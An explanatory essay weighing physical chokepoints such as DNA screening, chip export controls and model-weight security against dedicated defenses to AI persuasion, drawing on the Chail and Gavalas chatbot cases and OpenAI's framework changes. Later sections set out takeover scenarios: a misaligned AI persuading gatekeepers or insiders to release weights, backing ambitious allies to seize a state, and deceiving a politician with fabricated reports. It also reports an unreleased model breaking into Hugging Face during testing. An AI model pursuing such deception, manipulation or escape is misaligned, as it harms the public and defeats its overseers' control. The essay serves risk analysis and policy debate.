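# Whether chokepoints on physical action make dedicated defenses against AI persuasion unnecessary

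## What chokepoints and persuasion defenses are

An AI system could cause large-scale harm by persuading people to do what it cannot do itself. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed two kinds of protection. Some measures guard the things a harmful plan would need, such as synthetic DNA or advanced computer chips. Others try to keep AI systems from influencing people at all. Some people argue that good physical safeguards make measures against persuasion unnecessary. Others argue that an AI system can persuade the people who operate those safeguards or write the rules for them.

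A criminal case in England involved most parts of this problem on a small scale. On Christmas Day 2021, a police protection officer in the private grounds of Windsor Castle met a masked 19-year-old with a loaded crossbow, who said he was there to kill the Queen. For three weeks, Jaswant Singh Chail had been talking to Sarai, a companion he had created in the chatbot app Replika. When Chail wrote that he was an assassin, the chatbot replied that it was impressed, the Slough Observer reported from the trial. When he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, it reassured him, according to *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023).

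The chatbot did not give Chail the idea. He told a psychiatrist that he had conceived the plan early in 2021, mainly to avenge the Amritsar massacre of 1919, and he bought the crossbow in November, before he opened his Replika account. Some of Sarai's messages encouraged him, but one told him that his purpose was to live, and he later told police that he had remembered it when he gave himself up. Still, the consultant in charge of his care thought that Chail, lonely and suicidal, would have been particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement.

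Chail had to find a weapon and get near the Queen, whatever the source of his resolve. The Ministry of Defence Police rejected his application in April 2021, and he applied to several branches of the armed forces but withdrew or gave up. The prosecutor told the court that these failures thwarted his first plan and led to a second. The Jersey Evening Post's *Star Wars fan encouraged to kill late Queen by AI chatbot jailed* reports that the court also heard he had tried to get a gun on the dark web. He eventually ordered a crossbow online, bought an emergency escape ladder from Amazon and used the ladder to get into the grounds.

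A *chokepoint* is a step that a harmful plan must pass through and that a small number of people or firms can block. The guarded ground around the Queen was a chokepoint, but the sale of ladders was not, because many shops sell them. A *gatekeeper* is a person who runs a chokepoint or can open it, such as an officer on guard, a reviewer of DNA orders, a licensing official, or a security engineer. Chail first planned to become a gatekeeper. If the police had hired him, he would have been an *insider*, someone who misuses authorized access, either knowingly or because they were deceived.

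*Persuasion* means changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. *Manipulation* is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment. *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (Chow, 2026) describes an alleged example from a lawsuit against Google. Joel Gavalas alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot told his son Jonathan that Joel was a foreign asset, and that it pretended to trace a parked car's license plate to federal agents. He also alleges that it sent Jonathan, who carried knives, to destroy a truck near Miami airport and leave no witnesses. No truck came. Jonathan killed himself a few days later, in October 2025. Google says the conversations were part of a long fantasy role play, and that Gemini referred him to a crisis hotline many times. If the father's account is right, this was manipulation.

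Neither case establishes that the chatbot had a plan of its own. The worry about large-scale harm concerns a *misaligned AI*, which pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and might recruit followers because they are useful to it. Safety researchers most fear *AI takeover*, in which AI systems gain power that people cannot take back. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) included persuasion among the AI capabilities that ought to trigger costly precautions. One of his reasons was that "rogue" AIs with strong persuasive powers could manipulate an AI company's employees into getting around the company's safety and security protections. He added that it was unclear whether persuasion that strong would ever emerge.

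### Five chokepoints

If a misaligned AI found a follower as determined as Chail but wanted a pandemic instead of an assassination, the follower could not buy everything needed from Amazon. The table lists five places where someone might stop this follower or one with a different task.

| Chokepoint | What passes through it | Who checks | Law or custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis | Made-to-order genetic material, including pieces of virus genomes | Order reviewers and screening software at DNA makers | Mostly custom; in the US, increasingly a condition of federal research money |
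| Advanced chips and data centers | The computing power that trains and runs large AI models | Exporters, and licensing officers at the US Commerce Department | Law, for sales abroad and some remote use |
| Model weights | The numbers that make up a trained AI model; whoever copies them can run it | Security engineers at the company that trained the model | Mainly company policy |
| Controlled materials | Dangerous pathogens, nuclear material, certain toxic chemicals | Licensed suppliers and laboratories, and government inspectors | Mainly law |
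| Guarded sites and systems | Entry to places such as palaces, power stations and weapons stores, and to the computers that run them | Guards, vetting officers and system administrators | Law for many military and nuclear sites, the owner's policy for most others |

DNA synthesis is the step that biosecurity specialists most often call a chokepoint. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), describes a comparison of more than 200 points at which someone might interrupt the making of a biological weapon, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets. The researchers who made the comparison found none as promising as synthetic DNA. Almost every way of engineering a virus that could cause a pandemic requires it. A reviewer can also learn something about intent from a DNA order, which shows both the sequence and the customer, whereas an order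 for petri dishes reveals very little. Gene-length DNA is also hard to make, so only about 200 firms do it, roughly a third of them in China and a quarter in the United States.

*Synthesis screening*, in which DNA makers check what customers order and who the customers are, began as a voluntary practice, and few laws have required it. Members of an industry consortium have screened orders for more than a decade, but other firms let orders through. IFP's staff had a short fragment of the Ebola genome shipped to a coworking office without being asked any questions. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, the policy requires anyone who takes federal money for life-science research to buy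 synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals may still buy wherever they like. Coverage is also uneven elsewhere. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) notes that many providers, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, have no explicit mandate to screen.

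The chokepoint for chips is *export controls*, legal limits on selling certain goods abroad, which the United States applies to the most advanced AI chips. Until recently, a customer who could not buy the chips might still rent time on them in a third country's data center. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2026) issued a rule meant to close that route. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), chips now need a license if they are for data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. These controls depend on nationality and destination, so they don't apply to a follower inside the United States who rents computing power from an American cloud company. This chokepoint is therefore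 less suited to stopping a persuaded individual than DNA screening is.

Model weights differ from the other items because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, and nobody can recall the copy. The weights may also be the misaligned AI itself, in which case a follower who carries them out of the company frees it from its developer's control. Karnofsky describes strong security for weights as making theft difficult even for attackers with help from insiders, and he expects that to take long preparation. When he wrote, in December 2024, three leading companies had published detailed voluntary frameworks that tied such precautions to their models' capabilities.

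Controls on pathogens and nuclear material are the oldest of the five, apart from walls and guards. DNA synthesis weakened the controls on pathogens, because a person with enough skill can now build some viruses from ordered fragments and a genome published online, without having to obtain the virus itself. Karnofsky also thinks it plausible that a person with the right expertise could make some chemical or biological weapons on a modest budget, without any particularly hard-to-obtain materials. This is compatible with IFP's finding about DNA, which concerns only engineered pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Together, the two statements mean that a list of chokepoints covers some kinds of catastrophe much better than others.

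### Dedicated persuasion defenses

A DNA maker that refuses an order has no need to know who talked the customer into placing it. A *dedicated persuasion defense* starts from the other end. It is a measure whose purpose is to stop AI from influencing people, whatever they would then do. The main ones are these:

- Developers train their models not to manipulate, so that a model declines to deceive users or exploit their weaknesses.
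- Developers or outside platforms monitor the messages that AI systems send, and step in when a conversation looks dangerous.
- Platforms and AI companies label AI content, so that people know when a machine wrote a text or made a video.
- Platforms and employers verify identity, so that an AI cannot easily pose as a colleague or run *sockpuppets*, fake online identities that pose as independent people.
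- Schools, governments and employers prepare the public, or a smaller number of key staff, to recognize manipulation and resist it.

These measures act at different times and fail in different ways. Training comes first, but it is least dependable in the case that matters most here, a misaligned AI, which is by definition one whose training did not produce the aims its developers wanted. Monitoring does not rely on the model's good behavior, but somebody has to act on what it finds. In the Gavalas case, the father alleges that his son's messages set off 38 "sensitive query" flags inside Google, and that Google neither restricted the account nor intervened. Labels and identity checks work against disguise, so they would have done little for Chail, who had created Sarai himself, or for Gavalas, if Google is right that Gemini made clear to him that it was an AI.

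Before paying for any of this, a company would want to know how persuasive its models are. Karnofsky suggests testing this by challenging professional persuaders to use AI to beat the best existing methods, measured for instance in votes changed per dollar. Even if the models score high, he thinks that in some cases it may be better to allow AI persuasion widely, because a ban that most people obey gives an advantage to the few who don't. That reasoning suits election campaigns, but it applies less well to a misaligned AI that is trying to persuade one engineer in private.

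Some precautions fall on the border between the two groups. A company might require two employees to approve every export of model weights. This rule would block an AI that had persuaded only one of them, but it would also block someone who had bribed or threatened one of them, and its purpose is to guard the weights, so it counts as part of the chokepoint. A course that teaches the same two employees how an AI might try to manipulate them is a persuasion defense. Much of the disagreement depends on this distinction, because someone who counts every protection for gatekeepers as part of the chokepoint will much more easily conclude that chokepoints are enough.

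### Three meanings of "unnecessary"

People who call persuasion defenses unnecessary may be making any of three claims, and the answer may differ from one to the next.

The boldest claim is that the defenses add nothing. If the chokepoints hold, measures against persuasion don't change the risk of catastrophe, however many people an AI persuades. One realistic route to catastrophe that avoids every chokepoint, or uses persuasion to open one, would refute this. The claim also has to be limited to catastrophe, because Jonathan Gavalas's death did not depend on synthetic DNA, chips or anything else in the table, and neither would the manipulation of an election, one of the dangers on Karnofsky's list. Someone could want persuasion defenses to prevent such harms and still think them useless against AI takeover.

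A more modest claim is that persuasion defenses may do some good, but the same money would do more good at a chokepoint. IFP counts fewer than 50 people in the world who work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis, and it cites an estimate that mandatory screening in the United Kingdom would return £3.50 in avoided harm for every £1 spent. Comparing that with a persuasion defense, such as monitoring chatbot conversations, would require a similar estimate, which depends on how often AI persuasion leads people to do dangerous things. IFP's modeling also suggests that screening achieves very little while only a few firms do it, and that its value climbs quickly once more than half of them do. A pound spent on screening may therefore be worth more or less in five years than it is now, which could reverse the ranking.

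The last claim is that only gatekeepers need persuasion defenses, along with the officials and legislators who decide what gatekeepers must check. On this view, the general public can do without these defenses because an ordinary person whom an AI has persuaded still has to get past a gatekeeper. That would make the job far smaller. About 200 firms make gene-length DNA, so an organization could conceivably train everyone who reviews their orders. Rule-makers are harder to protect separately from the public. The new American policy on DNA is an executive policy, so a later administration can revise it, and administrations answer to voters. If an AI could weaken a control by persuading enough of the public that the control was a nuisance, nearly everyone would need protection.

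## The case that chokepoints are enough

The boldest claim, that dedicated persuasion defenses add nothing against catastrophe, rests on a short argument:

1. A catastrophe needs physical means, such as a pathogen, fissile material or the chips that run a powerful AI system.
2. Those means pass through few hands.
3. The people who check requests at those points can refuse a dangerous one, whatever the motive of the person asking.
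4. So it matters little how an AI won that person over, and a measure that would have stopped the AI from doing so adds little protection.

Few people hold that chokepoints alone are enough. The parts of the argument come from different writers, most of whom were thinking about terrorists and criminals who use AI, not about a misaligned AI that uses people. Nearly all of them also recommend other defenses.

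### Where the premises come from

The idea that harm needs physical means appears in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023), which breaks misuse into a chain of steps and looks for places to interrupt it. Someone who wants to produce a toxin designed by an AI also needs the ingredients, which the AI cannot supply. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, apply the same reasoning to biological weapons in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They accept that AI may make information easier to get, but argue that an attacker would still have to obtain materials, gain access to specialized equipment and apply tacit know-how, which people learn by practice and can't easily write down.

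Know-how is probably the least secure of these barriers, because AI systems teach well. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company decides whether a model is too dangerous to release, requires extra safeguards once a model can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. The more AI helps with skills, the more the case for chokepoints has to rely on materials and equipment. That case is strongest for nuclear weapons, where OpenAI lists fissile material, specialized equipment and ballistics as "significant physical barriers" and adds that much of the necessary expertise is classified.

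Computer attacks can bypass chokepoints on physical goods. OpenAI counts the hacking of military or industrial systems among the possible routes to catastrophe, and a hacker doesn't need a controlled substance. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the company's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Persuasion defenses wouldn't stop an attack that software carries out alone either, because the AI doesn't need to persuade anyone. Computer attacks therefore count against the idea that chokepoints are enough, but they favor persuasion defenses only if the AI needs a person to let it in.

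The evidence that only a few organizations handle dangerous technologies is strongest for chips. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out that few companies can make the processors that run leading AI models and that most AI computing power is in large data centers. DNA synthesis is less concentrated, since about 200 separate companies in many countries make gene-length DNA alone.

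Hendrycks and his co-authors also give the reason for ignoring motive. They think governments can restrain one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects, because governments have intentions that a threat can influence. Terrorists are less predictable, so Hendrycks and his co-authors want to limit what terrorists can do, which doesn't require finding out what any particular person wants. They did not have an AI's human followers in mind, but such followers would be unpredictable in much the same way.

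None of these authors concludes that persuasion hardly matters. Kapoor and Narayanan come closest when they say that better controls on biological materials help "regardless of whether biorisks are from AI". By similar reasoning, the controls would help regardless of what an AI told the customer. But this holds only if the persuaded person is a customer and not a gatekeeper, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that employees of AI companies might release model weights for ideological reasons.

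### How three of the checks work

A customer who orders synthetic DNA sends the maker a sequence of letters. Software compares the sequence with those of known pathogens, and the maker checks who the customer is. If either check raises a concern, a human reviewer decides whether the maker should produce the DNA.

Comparing sequences fits the argument very well because a piece of a dangerous virus has the same sequence whether the customer is a terrorist, a prankster or someone who trusts a chatbot too much. Customer checks fit it less well because they concern a person's identity and record. A respected scientist who has been persuaded by an AI still has a good record, so the check can't detect the persuasion. It protects the public only by keeping dangerous sequences from people with no recognized need for them.

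For chips, the main steps are licensing exports, tracking shipments and checking how buyers use the chips. Export licensing already exists, but Hendrycks and colleagues propose a stricter version in which a seller would apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security for a license that identifies the chips, the recipient and any intended transfers. Companies with a good record could earn exemptions, but they would have to tell the authorities about every resale or move.

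After delivery, enforcement officers would visit the buyer's data center and compare the chips there with the declared inventory. Tamper-evident cameras could cover the time between visits, and satellite images could reveal undeclared data centers. Chips could also report their location to within tens or hundreds of kilometers by measuring how long signals take to arrive from several known places. That is usually enough to identify the country, and a chip in the wrong one could shut down. These features would probably be imperfect, and the proposal is to add them to export controls. If officers found chips in unauthorized hands, the offender could face fines, criminal charges or a ban on future purchases.

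The check on model weights happens inside the company that trained the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, says that employees should have access only to what their jobs require and must prove their identity in more than one way. The company logs each use of that access and reviews the logs. For unreleased weights, the framework adds encryption and approval by more than one person. An engineer who wanted to copy those weights would therefore need both access and a colleague's approval, and the attempt would be logged.

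Requiring a colleague's consent gives some protection even when an AI has persuaded an employee at the chokepoint, because the requirement works whatever the first employee's motive. The protection is much weaker if the same message would persuade both employees.

All three checks have gaps in coverage.

### Guarding the AI or guarding the materials

*Superintelligence Strategy* is the most developed attempt to base AI security on controlling physical things. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Their strategy combines deterrence between states, economic and military competitiveness, and nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. Nonproliferation is the most relevant part here, and its aim for computing power is to "treat advanced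 AI chips like we treat enriched uranium".

They argue that export controls helped make catastrophes from weapons of mass destruction rare by restricting critical inputs, such as fissile material for nuclear weapons and certain precursors for chemical ones. They think chips play a similar part in AI, because the computing power used to build a model largely determines what it can do. They cite a correlation of more than 95 percent between computing power and performance on standard tests. Officials can also count chips, unlike ideas, because chips are physical objects.

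The history is less decisive than it sounds. Attacks with such weapons may have been rare partly because few people wanted to carry them out, or because the work was too difficult even for those who had the materials. These explanations are hard to separate using the historical record. The correlation also concerns making powerful models, which takes enormous resources, so it is weak evidence about what one persuaded person would need to cause harm.

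Hendrycks and colleagues add two more layers. Companies should protect model weights, and they should treat requests to their models somewhat as a DNA maker treats orders. That means training the models to refuse help with weapons, filtering inputs and outputs, and verifying the identity of customers who want access to sensitive abilities. These defenses are meant to overlap and make up for one another's weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible to protect weights against the most capable states, so they aim to protect them against well-resourced terrorist groups and ideological insiders. A very capable misaligned AI could be harder to stop than either of those.

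In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the main defenses against misuse belong downstream of the model, at the points where an attacker would try to use its help. Their 2026 essay gives examples from biology, where governments and companies could screen synthetic DNA orders better, track access to dangerous materials, and use AI to judge the risk of new compounds. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly includes using AI to strengthen society's defenses so that severe harm still takes considerable resources, but as one layer among several, alongside training models to refuse harmful requests.

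Kapoor and Narayanan criticize strategies like the one Hendrycks and his co-authors propose. They write that nonproliferation for AI is "brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint". Nuclear weapons are hard to build without enriched uranium, but Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent for AI. The main techniques are public, and they estimate that models anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best. Export controls can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only months. If someone found a much cheaper way to train models, the delay could disappear, and a society that had invested in nothing else would be badly exposed.

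Their objection is strong against using chip controls to keep abilities scarce, but weaker against guarding the weights of a particular misaligned AI. Even if another company publishes an equally capable model, the misaligned AI's developer still has good reason to keep it locked up. The objection also doesn't apply to DNA screening, which is the best-supported chokepoint on the list because both groups of authors favor it.

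Defending downstream of the model also includes more than guarding chokepoints. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which abilities exist or how far they have spread. The definition covers loss of control as well as misuse by people. Both screening DNA orders and teaching people to recognize manipulation would count. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly want to spread defenses across society. Their reasoning supports funding DNA screening, but it does not yet justify leaving persuasion defenses unfunded.

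### Reasons to prefer a chokepoint

A single check can stop people whatever led them to attempt harm. A DNA maker that refuses an order for part of a dangerous virus stops a customer persuaded by an AI, one who came up with the plan alone, and one acting under threat. A persuasion defense can help only with the first. Chail, who had his plan before he started using a chatbot, still had to get past a guard. However, each check covers only one kind of harm, so screening DNA doesn't protect a power station.

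Chokepoints are also easier to test. An auditor can place trial orders with several DNA makers and compare which ones refuse. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps before an attacker does. OpenAI says it will have outside auditors check its security controls regularly and have testers try to break in.

No trial of this kind can test persuasion both realistically and harmlessly. To learn whether an AI could turn an engineer against her employer, someone would have to let it try. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that an AI safety researcher, speaking anonymously to *Fortune*, called persuasion hard to evaluate before a model's release and a more amorphous risk than weapons or cyberattacks. This is a good reason to have more confidence in a tested DNA check than in an untested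 persuasion defense, but it isn't evidence that persuasion is less dangerous.

Chokepoints also pose less risk to freedom of speech, because a persuasion defense acts on communication and refusing to sell a piece of DNA does not. Kapoor and Narayanan give two examples of how limits on information can go wrong. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. Congress eventually passed a much narrower version, which applied to people who knowingly aided a crime. The federal government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations removed those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

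The two authors use these cases to argue against restrictions on AI models, but the cases also apply to some persuasion defenses. Monitoring private conversations with chatbots is intrusive, and requiring everyone to prove their identity online would end anonymous speech. This objection hardly applies to a company that trains its own model not to deceive people, since that limits the model and not its users. Chokepoints also restrict liberty somewhat. A biologist who orders DNA must give up some privacy, and a company may have to wait for permission to sell its chips.

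A failed attempt at a chokepoint also leaves a trace. A DNA maker that refuses an order knows what the customer wanted and something about who the customer is. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a company that verifies its customers can revoke a suspicious user's access, and that the user will then find it harder to return. In nuclear trade, allied governments share information about suspicious activity. By contrast, an AI that fails to persuade one person can try another, and the first person may never report the conversation. Conversations with commercial chatbots can leave traces too, but a trace is of little use unless someone acts on it. In the Gavalas lawsuit, the father alleges that conversations were flagged and nobody acted on the flags.

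### OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework

OpenAI once treated persuasion as one of the main dangers of its models. The original *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dates from December 2023, defined levels of persuasive ability, as it did for cyberattacks and weapons. At the highest level, Critical, a model could produce content able to "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest. On April 15, 2025, OpenAI published a second version that left out persuasion. Goldman and Kahn report that the company would no longer assess its models for this danger before releasing them.

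The new version tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To join that list, a risk must meet five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a way in which the ability would lead to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests can follow the ability closely.
- Severe: the harm would mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
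- Net new: nobody could have caused the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or would have no feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI stated that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which criteria they fail. It also argued that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". OpenAI announced the change in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), where it said it would handle persuasion in other ways, including its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also mentioned its support for standards and state laws on labeling the origin of AI content.

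The decision gives the chokepoint argument less support than it might seem to. Several of the measures OpenAI kept are dedicated persuasion defenses, and it did not say that physical barriers make persuasion harmless. It reasoned from physical barriers only in the case of nuclear weapons, and even then it moved the risk to a second list for further research instead of dropping it. Neither list names persuasion, but the research list covers part of it under "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long plan without human direction. OpenAI's definition includes successful social engineering, which means tricking people into giving information or access. That could cover a model that persuaded a gatekeeper to give it access, but not one that changed public opinion.

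Experts disagreed about the change. The anonymous researcher thought it reasonable to deal with disinformation and malicious persuasion through OpenAI's terms of service. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the downgrade a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, said the downgrade ignored context, because persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states.

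The reply most relevant to the chokepoint argument is the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He could find only one technical reason for leaving persuasion out of the framework, which was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He sees some sense in that requirement, since people can wait to deal with a problem if they can repair it after it starts. But he thinks persuasion could be impossible to undo, because the people who would have to undo it might have been persuaded not to try. A model at the old Critical level could presumably convince its testers that it was not at that level. He thinks OpenAI was worried only about "mundane and reversible" persuasion, and he doubts that the danger will stay that way.

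Mowshowitz's argument applies only to an AI far more persuasive than any OpenAI was describing in 2025, though he believes the trouble would start well below the Critical level. Someone who relies on chokepoints could answer that even a person who can't be talked out of their new beliefs still needs the DNA. That answer works if the person is a customer, but not if they are a reviewer or an official who decides what reviewers must check.

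OpenAI has since restored the subject in one document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" among four systemic risks and defines it to include influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. For the other three risks (cyberattacks, weapons, and loss of control), OpenAI describes three levels of ability and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. For manipulation, OpenAI sets no levels, calls its approach "exploratory", and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The definition also doesn't specifically mention an AI that tries to win over one engineer or licensing officer.

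The *Preparedness Framework* is still in use alongside the newer document. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework, but Constantin attributes this to the Hugging Face break-in and the hacking abilities of a coming model, Astra, not to any new concern about persuasion. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI was still judging that model under the existing framework. OpenAI has also revised its Model Spec, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar overall to the previous one. As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for the framework, so persuasion is still not among the dangers it must test a model for before release.

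## The case that persuasion needs its own defenses

People who want dedicated persuasion defenses can raise three objections to relying on chokepoints:

- An AI could win over gatekeepers. Screening fails if the reviewer who ought to refuse an order has come to trust the AI that wants it filled.
- An AI could loosen the rules by persuading officials, or the voters they answer to. The reviewer would then be following the rules in letting the order through.
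- An AI could gain power, or help someone else gain it, without anything that a gatekeeper controls.

Evidence about insiders and lobbying helps show whether gatekeepers and rules would hold. A more basic objection is that a catastrophe doesn't have to begin with physical means. An AI takeover is a change in who holds power, and people routinely hand over power without touching anything dangerous, as when voters elect a president, a president appoints a general, or a minister follows an adviser's recommendation. Someone who gains high office can then get controlled materials, because many of the gatekeepers report to them.

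### An ally who rises through politics

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay, describes how an AI that wanted to run a country could start by helping a person with the same ambition. The AI picks several ambitious people, helps each pursue power, and puts more effort into whoever makes progress. Twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build the infrastructure and weapons they wanted, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb. The physical means therefore come at the end of the plan, when the AI's ally already commands a state.

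The essay grew out of the author's debate with a friend who thought there is "mostly an efficient market for power". On this view, so many people already compete for power that nobody can gain it easily, and societies adapt to new tricks and push back. The author answers that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon all gained power despite the competition. Even if luck helped them, Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opening, and an AI could also wait for one. Unemployment caused by AI might even create the crisis it needs. Lenin and Hitler also wrote about their plans years before carrying them out, which suggests that their success wasn't only luck.

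These examples are weak evidence because they include only people who succeeded. The author concedes that most people with such ambitions fail, but argues that an AI could make up for this by backing many of them. If it backed 50 allies, each with an independent 2 percent chance of taking power, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. But the attempts would not be independent, because all the allies would be linked to the same AI and investigators who exposed one could find the others. The real chance might therefore be much lower.

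In a quicker plan from the essay, an AI wins over the head of an AI company. It could then plant spyware in the code that the company's models write for customers, and reach nearly a billion people through the company's chatbots. But this person is also a gatekeeper for the company's model weights, so the plan partly depends on getting through a chokepoint. A rule that no executive can change or release a model alone would make the plan harder.

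One reader asked what the AI would do with its power if it still needed people to run everything. Another replied that it would convince everyone that researchers had made AI safe, speed up the development of robots that could replace human workers, and then take over. That plan would require many chips and factories, but people would supply them willingly.

### A small group that seizes the state

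Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, and any of these can refuse to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, describes how AI could remove that limit. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to one person. The head of an AI company could secretly train its systems to serve him, and have each generation build the same loyalty into the next. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, break into computers, plan and persuade.

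Much of this could be lawful at the time. A government may buy AI for its ministries and let the staff shrink. The unlawful step, such as telling military drones to put the leader's orders above the constitution, could come later, when few people remain who might refuse.

This scenario weakens the chokepoint argument more than it strengthens the case for persuasion defenses. Its main danger is that a leader would no longer have to win people over, so defenses against persuasion would help little. Persuasion matters more in a slower version described by Forethought, in which a leader uses AI for propaganda, political strategy and finding legal gaps in constitutional safeguards. The plotters are also human, and a misaligned AI is involved only if it backs them or if the systems that seem loyal to them have other aims.

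### An adviser who is usually right

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, another online essay, asks the reader to imagine being a busy politician with an excellent AI adviser. The politician once ignored its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI falsely reports that a longtime human adviser is disloyal. It has also fabricated a think tank report that criticizes the man's record on foreign policy. Constituent emails, some of them fake, demand what he advised against. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the AI offers the weakest it can find.

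The politician may lawfully stop listening to the man, so gatekeepers have nothing to refuse. The politician also has good reason to believe the AI, which has usually been right, so resisting it is very different from resisting a salesman. The author expects an AI to convince people only of things that are somewhat strange and hard to check, not that 1 + 1 = 3.

Governments might adopt AI too slowly for any of this to happen, but the essay points out that in January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. Someone else might expose the lie, but the author doubts that this would be enough, because the AI may also choose what the politician reads, and people often keep false beliefs when others try to correct them. A second AI could catch the first if it had the goal and the opportunity. Officials who distrust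 their AI advisers might avoid being deceived, but they would work more slowly and could lose out to rivals who trust theirs.

This is a pessimistic thought experiment that assumes an AI its developers can't easily correct and other AIs that may collude with it. Human advisers have always lied to politicians too, and most governments survive it. The danger would be greater if officials could no longer judge the advice. Christiano (2023) described how such a world might come about in a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. He pictured AI systems running factories and investment firms, very few people understanding the most important fields, and other AI systems doing most of the monitoring. Similarly, Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari as worrying less about AI creating a virus than about people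 having "no idea what is happening anymore".

Of the three cases, the trusted adviser most clearly supports dedicated persuasion defenses, because the harm comes from the deception itself. The essay suggests some defenses that would suit a government. Officials could have competing AI systems check one another's advice and keep copies of the same system from sharing a large memory across departments. Outside researchers could test models for honesty and publicize the lies they find.

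### Handing over authority on purpose

People might also give AI authority openly, because they think it decides better than they do. AI leaders were already arguing about this in public when Mills (2026) published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* in late November. The article, citing people familiar with internal discussions, reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic expect people to hand authority to superintelligent systems and think that in many cases people should. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people ought to prefer once statistics show that the cars are safer. Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had told *The New York Times* that people would want AI to take over decisions on which lives depend. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge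 even if they decided worse.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. A second article, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), reports that he opposes letting AI govern but often favors letting it complete a task such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its original report.

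Other leaders had already rejected a handover. Alexandr Wang, now head of AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be "okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and OpenAI's Sam Altman called the idea terrible, according to Castro. But Dean Ball, who leads long-term strategy work at OpenAI, thinks much of the industry expects a handover. In a lecture reported by The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people share this "silent consensus" because they think a handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

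The dispute is poor evidence that anyone is about to let AI govern, since none of the executives involved publicly proposed it. Still, Amodei's distinction may be hard to keep in a government office. Drafting a decision on one export license is a task, but if an AI drafts every such decision and the officer signs them all, the AI largely sets export policy, even though nobody voted to let it.

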